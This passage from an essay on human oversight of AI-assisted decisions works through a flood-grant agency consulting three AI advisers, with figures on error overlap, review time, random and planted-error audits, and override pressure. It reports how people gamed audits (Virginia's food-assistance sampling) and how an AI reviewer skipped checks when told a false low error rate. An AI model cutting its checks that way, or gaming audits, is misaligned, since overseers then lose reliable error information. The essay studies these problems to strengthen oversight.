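An employer can reduce this fear by keeping the adviser's record of false alarms with the dissent, so that later reviewers can judge how seriously a reasonable person would have taken it. It can also review overruled dissents without hindsight, as the NHS reviews missed cancers. Before it blames an employee for approving an error, it should check whether that person had the time and authority to catch it. Otherwise a rule meant to protect the public can make the employee a "moral crumple zone", someone who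 takes the blame for an error they could not have prevented.

### The case against human-oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules like these can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and found that they mainly restrict decisions made solely by machines, insist that officials keep their discretion, or require "meaningful" human input. All three approaches rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do this.

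If that is right, Green argued, the rules also let an agency defend a faulty or controversial system by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. The human makes the system look safe enough to use and takes the blame when it fails. The agency's leaders and the company that sold the system can avoid hard questions, though they had far more control over how it works. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) makes a related criticism, that EU law pays too little attention to the quality of oversight and to the overseer's place in the organization.

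Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve that justification before the agency adopted the system.

Newer rules already do some of what Green proposed. The American memorandum requires testing and an independent review before deployment, and Canada requires departments to publish their impact assessments. The CJEU's ruling in the SCHUFA case also makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by putting a human at the end of the process. But none of these rules requires an organization to show, before it starts using a system, that its own reviewers catch the system's mistakes. That requirement was the most useful part of Green's proposal, and an organization could meet it in a week by testing reviewers on a set of old cases.

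Another reply is that a person does more than catch errors. Van Terheyden eventually got his money because a doctor with no stake in the denial read his file and could explain why the test was necessary. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to tell an official about a circumstance that the forms didn't cover, and the official may have the power to make an exception. An appeal to a person is worth having even if that person would do badly at spotting errors in a thousand routine cases.

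The evidence on whether people can catch errors is also less bleak than Green's conclusion. Warren's breast-screening arbitrators rejected most of the AI system's false alarms, but also some correct flags. They had training, time, the original images and a narrow question to answer. The clerks in Poland and the doctors at Cigna had much less to work with. Green is probably right about rules that only require a human somewhere in the process, and such rules are easy enough to follow that organizations will be tempted to do nothing more. A rule does more good when it specifies what the person must read and gives them the power to say no. California's rule comes close to doing this.

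## A worked grant decision with three AI advisers

Imagine an agency that gives small businesses grants of £5,000 each to protect their premises against floods. It receives 400 applications a month and approves or rejects each one, mostly based on documents such as a lease, a flood map and a payroll record. It wants its two grants officers to consult three AI advisers from different companies.

Nobody has tested the whole workflow below. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. So several steps are based on studies of people who had nothing at stake, and some are based only on judgment.

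### Before the first application

The agency names one officer as decision owner for each application before anyone opens it, because when several people share responsibility, each may leave the checking to the others. In Kansas, five lawyers signed the same briefs and none checked the citations. The agency also requires a manager who wants a different decision to make it and sign it, though this second rule is based on judgment.

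Once its lawyers confirm that the law allows AI advice, the agency limits the panel to applications that written rules and documents can settle. If a business asks for a hardship exception, the agency decides without AI, since no document could show which adviser was right about fairness. This limit is also a judgment call, though the breast-screening arbitrators did well partly because their question was narrow. If an adviser returns no answer, the application gets a full review, because a missing answer doesn't count as agreement.

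The agency then tries the arrangement on 200 old applications, half of them with a mistake planted in the advice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show that a test of this size gives only a rough estimate. If a team catches 50 of 100 errors and wrongly objects to 5 of 100 clean cases, its true catch rate at that level of false alarms could be from about 31 to 69 per cent. The test is therefore precise enough to identify a very bad arrangement, but not to rank two officers.

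### From the file to the decision

The owner reads the file for about six minutes and records a provisional view (yes, no or "can't tell yet") with a confidence score from 1 to 5. The advisers' answers stay locked until both are recorded.

Answering first can make people resist good advice as well as bad, but it shows when the owner and the panel disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba found that a unanimous panel can lead people to abandon correct answers, so an owner who disagrees with a unanimous panel must give the application a full review before changing their mind.

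The "can't tell yet" option also needs the lock. In one study from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time. People who could ask an AI almost never declined, although they were equally free to.

The confidence score helps later reviewers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose answer differed from the AI's switched 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident and 36 per cent when most confident. This comes from an unplanned analysis of only 27 people, but it suggests looking closely at decisions where a very confident owner dismissed a warning.

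Each adviser gets the same question in a separate session, with no hint of who is asking or which answer that person wants. Advisers A and B receive the complete file. Adviser C receives the supporting documents without the application form, so a mistake on the form can't mislead all three. Shared evidence caused shared omissions in Gun's study of loan terms, but this way of dividing the file is a guess.

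Some evidence supports asking several models. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in psychology papers, calls different models "surprisingly uncorrelated" in the errors they can catch. But it did not measure false alarms, and finding a flaw in a paper is a different task from answering yes or no.

The owner's screen shows the advisers' reasons first, starting with any dissent and linking each reason to a page in the file. The vote count comes next, and a summary comes last, if at all. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products from an AI summary and customer reviews. The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more. These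 findings about shoppers may not apply to grants officers, but the agency can change the order at no cost.

People may ignore a disagreement shown on the screen, so Mishra and colleagues suggest stating what the disagreement means for the system's reliability. The agency can do this once it has its own figures for how often the majority was wrong when the advisers disagreed in past cases.

The owner now writes down the fact the answer depends on and opens the document that settles it. In a split case, the owner checks every disputed fact. Mostafavi skipped this step, and adding a similar check stopped the false findings in the simulated office.

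The owner makes the decision and writes a sentence or two of reasons, even when they agree with the panel, so that agreeing isn't less work. When the panel splits or the owner overrules a unanimous panel, the owner also files a dissent record. Software fills in the models, versions, prompts and documents.

After the owner signs but before the letter goes out, software picks a random tenth of the unanimous cases. An officer from another team reviews them in full without seeing the advice or the decision. Every three months, an uninvolved colleague rereads a dozen overruled dissents, and someone visits a random selection of funded premises. The visits can expose wrong approvals but not wrong refusals, so the colleague should reread some refusals too. The numbers and timing are judgment calls.

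### What happens to 400 applications

Suppose each adviser is wrong on 10 per cent of the applications, or 40 a month, and that 24 applications (6 per cent) mislead all three at once. Each adviser then makes 16 further errors among the other 376 applications, a rate of about 4.3 per cent. If those errors are independent:

all three right = 376 × 0.957³ ≈ 330 applications

exactly one wrong = 376 × 3 × 0.043 × 0.957² ≈ 44 applications

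exactly two wrong = 376 × 3 × 0.043² × 0.957 ≈ 2 applications

| Panel's answers | Applications | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 330 | 0 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 24 | 24 |
| Split, one adviser wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Split, two advisers wrong | 2 | 2 |

A majority vote is wrong on 26 applications, compared with 40 for a single adviser. But if the owner reviewed only the 46 applications on which the advisers disagreed, and got every one right, the errors would fall only from 26 to 24.

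These assumptions imply a correlation of about 0.57 between two advisers' errors, somewhat higher than the 0.38 to 0.46 that Chen measured in newer models. They also make the majority look unusually good in split cases, because outside the 24 shared errors two advisers are almost never wrong on the same case. If half of each adviser's 16 other errors were shared with one other adviser, the advisers would split on 36 cases and the majority would be wrong on 12 of them. Reviewing the splits would then be far more valuable. The agency can't know how its advisers' errors overlap until it has checked its own cases.

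The random tenth contains about 35 of the 354 unanimous applications:

expected errors in the sample = 35 × 24 ÷ 354 ≈ 2.4

A perfect reviewer would therefore find two or three errors in an average month, and none in about one month out of 13. One month's results are weak evidence of whether the advisers are improving. After a year, with about 420 applications checked, the agency would know the error rate to within about 2.4 percentage points.

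The sample misses more than 21 errors a month, so it is mainly useful for finding shared causes of error, like those in Gun's study. If the second officer finds that all three advisers misread one kind of lease, the agency can search for every application that includes one.

### How many hours it takes

The reading times here are assumptions, and an agency should replace them with its own.

| Work | Applications | Minutes each | Hours |
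|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and record a provisional view | 400 | 6 | 40.0 |
| Read the advice and check the decisive fact in unanimous cases | 354 | 4 | 23.6 |
| Review splits in full and write the record | 46 | 30 | 23.0 |
| Review the random sample in full | 35 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Total | | | 104.1 |

Giving all 400 applications a 30-minute review without AI would take 200 hours.

The table leaves out applications where the owner's provisional view contradicts a unanimous panel. Suppose there are 30 of these, and the panel is wrong on 10. Reviewing all 30 in full would add 15 hours and could catch most of the 10 errors. That would take less time per error found than any of the work in the table, although this result depends on an invented figure for how good a six-minute reading is.

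Suppose a manager allows 12 minutes per application, or 80 hours a month. The provisional views and short checks use 63.6 of those hours, which leaves 16.4 hours for the 81 full reviews in the table, or about 12 minutes each.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple formula for what a reviewer loses by hurrying:

share of errors found = 1 − e^(−t ÷ κ)

Here *t* is the time spent searching and κ is the average time needed to find an existing error. Suppose κ is 10 minutes and the reviewer first needs seven minutes to open the documents and find the relevant rule. A 30-minute review leaves 23 minutes for searching and finds about 90 per cent of errors. A 12-minute review leaves five minutes and finds about 40 per cent. If the manager allows ten minutes per application, each full review gets just over two minutes, so the reviewer runs out of time before starting to search.

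The files would look much the same in all three cases, each with a signature and a sentence of reasons. With only 16.4 hours, the agency could do 32 proper reviews and record that nobody had reviewed the other 49. By this formula, that would catch nearly as many errors as 81 hurried reviews, and the agency would know which decisions still needed review.

Confidence in the advisers can shorten reviews, just as a manager's limit can. Lijo had an AI reviewer check nine figures in each AI-drafted brief. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The test did not measure people's behaviour directly, but the agency should still give its officers the error rate from its own audits rather than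 the supplier's.

By the same formula, checking only a tenth of the unanimous cases may be too little. Reviewing all 354 in full would take 177 hours and find about 22 of the 24 errors, or roughly one every eight hours. If an officer's hour costs £30, finding each wrong decision on a £5,000 grant would cost about £250. On these figures, the agency should review every case in full if it can hire the staff, and at least a random tenth if it can't. Full review would be harder to justify for £200 grants, because finding each error would cost more than the grant itself.

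A 90 per cent catch rate may also be too optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a three-agent AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings. At those rates, the second officer would raise about four objections a month from the sample of 35, and only one would be right. Each objection should therefore go to arbitration before it changes a decision.

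### One complete record

In this invented case, the panel splits two to one and the owner sides with the minority.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 317, a garden centre; £5,000 for flood barriers |
| Decision owner | R. Osei, grants officer |
| Provisional view | Refuse; confidence 3 out of 5. "23 staff looks over the limit." Recorded on 3 December at 10.12, before the advice was available |
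| Advisers A and B | Refuse. The application form gives 23 staff, and the limit is 20. Both had the complete file |
| Adviser C | Approve. The payroll shows 17.5 full-time equivalents. Had the supporting documents without the form |
| Models and prompts | Versions, prompt and full answers attached; neutral question |
| Fact in dispute | Whether the limit counts people or working hours |
| Primary evidence | Scheme rule 4.2: fewer than 20 full-time equivalents, at 36 hours a week. November payroll, page 2: 12 people work 36 hours and 11 work 18 |
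| Owner's calculation | 12 + (11 × 18 ÷ 36) = 17.5 |
| Decision | Approve, 3 December at 10.51 |
| Reply to A and B | Both counted people. The rule counts hours |
| What would change the decision | Payroll records showing 20 or more full-time equivalents |
| Time and outside contact | 31 minutes; nobody contacted the owner about this case |
| Review | Check the March payroll in April; change the question on the form |

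The vote was three to one for refusal, counting the owner's first view. Adviser C's answer prevailed because the owner could check it against a payroll record and a rule. The "number of staff" field on the form can cause the same mistake on any application from a business with part-time workers. Some of those applications may have led to unanimous refusals, so the agency should search its past refusals for them.

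An owner shouldn't expect to side with the minority often, because under the main assumptions above, the minority is right in about two splits a month.

### How people game random audits

American states check samples of their own food assistance decisions and report their error rates to the federal government, which has paid bonuses to states with low rates. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia admitted that it hired a consultant in 2010 to lower its error rate. The consultant trained reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Virginia received bonuses for three years in which it used these methods.

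The problem probably went beyond Virginia. Agri-Pulse reports that eight states claimed error rates of 1.16 per cent or less in 2014, when the national rate was 3.66 per cent. Seven of them had been the consultant's clients, and federal officials later found problems in all eight. The federal Food and Nutrition Service suspended its annual report of error rates after it identified concerns in 2014.

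The flood agency's audit would be easy to game. If two of the 35 sampled files contain errors, the error rate is 5.7 per cent, but losing those two files would reduce it to zero. The agency can reduce the temptation by letting software draw the sample, paying no bonus for a low rate, and counting a missing file as an error until someone produces it. The second officer also shouldn't report to the grants manager.

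After a run of clean audits, the agency will be tempted to stop checking some type of application. Lijo calculates that the agency would need about 300 reviews without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate for that type was below 1 per cent. At 35 reviews a month, that would take more than eight months, even if every review covered the same type.

### Planted errors

Errors are rare, so a random audit will find few of them, and the agency can also plant some. Airports have done this for years by projecting images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who spotted more of the planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.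 This is good field evidence that planted errors help measure how well people catch real ones, though the screeners did better on the planted images than on the real items.

Scoring one airport screener reliably enough for a first indication took about 100 tests. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher level of reliability when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that level took more than 200 tests on average. If the agency plants 12 false applications a month, about the same proportion as at the airport, each officer sees six and would need almost 17 months to reach 100. The agency should therefore use the combined results to judge the workflow and leave them out of the officers' appraisals.

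Some airport screeners recognize planted test images because the images look artificial. A crime laboratory in Houston hid its tests more successfully. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes how a separate quality team sent in false cases with invented names, real street addresses and police paperwork. The analysts completed 901 of these cases between 2015 and 2018 and identified only 51 as tests. The flood agency could submit false applications in the same way, provided that they can't trigger a payment or delay a real applicant.

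An officer can also score perfectly by objecting to everything, so the agency has to count false alarms. A manager can raise everyone's score by planting easy mistakes, sometimes without meaning to. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that the AI models caught them all, and making harder ones required deleting text. A missing page in a lease would be a better test than a rent figure with an extra zero. Even then, as Gan and Gan point out, planted errors test only whether people can detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

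The agency should also score the final decision. Experts in *EduPanel* changed their own rating in 21 per cent of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted error and in 17 per cent of cases where it was correct, so noticing a problem often did not change their conclusion.

Results can also go missing. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, recommended that the federal airport security agency make airports submit complete results from their planted-image tests.

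### Counting overrides

A low override rate doesn't prove that an officer is careless, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high one doesn't prove good oversight. In the flood agency, an owner who handled every split perfectly would side with the minority in 2 of 46 cases on one set of assumptions and 12 of 36 on the other, so neither rate would make a sensible target.

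An officer who knows that the agency expects some overrides can overrule the panel on a few applications where nobody will complain, and one who wants to look thorough can leave a file open during lunch. So the agency should use unusual figures on overrides or reading time only as a reason to read some files. For example, if an officer hasn't overruled the panel for three months, a colleague could reread ten of that officer's decisions, though the three-month threshold is a judgment call.

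### An urgent application

A pharmacy's flood barrier fails on a Friday afternoon, and a storm is due on Saturday. The advisers can answer in minutes, so people will be tempted to save time on the human checks.

The owner still records a one-line provisional view and checks the decisive fact, but the full record can wait until Monday. If possible, the owner approves only the urgent part, such as £500 to hire a temporary barrier, and decides on the rest after a full review. If the payment can't be divided, the owner has to decide with less evidence and say so in the record.

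Time pressure may make the AI perform worse too. In simulated contract reviews by Ma and colleagues, removing time pressure did more than any other change they tested to get contracts to the right reviewer and to get the decisive problem noticed.

Staff could use this route to avoid full reviews, so the agency should count its urgent cases. If the count rises from five a month to fifty, the agency probably has too few officers or a bad deadline.

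### An owner who knows less than the advisers

A newly hired officer may be less reliable on the scheme's rules than any of the AI advisers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutoring decisions with help from an AI. When the AI displayed a wrong label, online participants made the wrong judgement 76 per cent of the time and trained tutors 66 per cent, so expertise helped, but not enough to rely on.

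The new officer can still check whether a payroll record shows what an adviser claims, but can't judge whether a barrier design will hold back a metre of water. A flood engineer has to decide that and sign for it, while the officer remains accountable for the grant decision. If the agency has no engineer, it shouldn't put the question to the panel, because nobody could tell a good answer from a bad one.

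A less expert owner should also refer cases more readily. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, a team working without its automated checker catches 50 per cent of errors if it accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound cases, and 79 per cent if it accepts them on 20 per cent. For the flood agency, the higher false-alarm rate would mean about 75 needless referrals a month instead of 19.

Experienced officers may lose skill as well. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study didn't establish that lost skill caused the drop. As a precaution, each officer could decide 20 applications a month without AI advice, much as American reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts to keep an active licence. The number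 20 is a guess. At 30 minutes each, these applications would take an officer ten hours a month.

### A manager who penalizes overrides

This is the hardest case for the workflow, and something like it seems to have happened. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents from NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. In 2022 it set its case managers a target of keeping patients' total days within 3 per cent of the prediction, and in 2023 it tightened this to less than 1 per cent. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, a case manager would miss the 2023 target if one patient stayed two extra days, unless another left early.

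Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, although she had also missed paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth denied giving staff incentives to use the tool to refuse care. It said doctors made the coverage decisions and the target was one of several measures.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the oversight principle that overriding a system should not harm a person's career. Some field evidence also suggests that decisions that depart from a tool's advice are worth protecting. In *Better Together?* (2025), an experiment in child protection, workers who could see an algorithm's advice made more equitable decisions than workers who couldn't. Their decisions were also more equitable than those the algorithm would have made alone, according to a simulation.

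The agency can withhold individual override figures from the grants manager and require anyone who presses an owner about a case to put the request in the record. Officers also need someone outside their management to complain to. Reviewers in Virginia told their supervisors that the consultant's methods lacked integrity, and Virginia admitted that their manager then pressured and intimidated them.

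None of this will stop a determined manager from pressing officers to agree with the panel. With only two officers, even team totals roughly reveal who is overruling it, and the manager still writes their appraisals. Someone more senior has to be willing to step in. That person could compare the officers' provisional views with their final decisions. If an officer initially disagrees with the panel on 30 applications a month but ends up agreeing on every one, the officer may have learned not to argue, although the panel may also be remarkably good.
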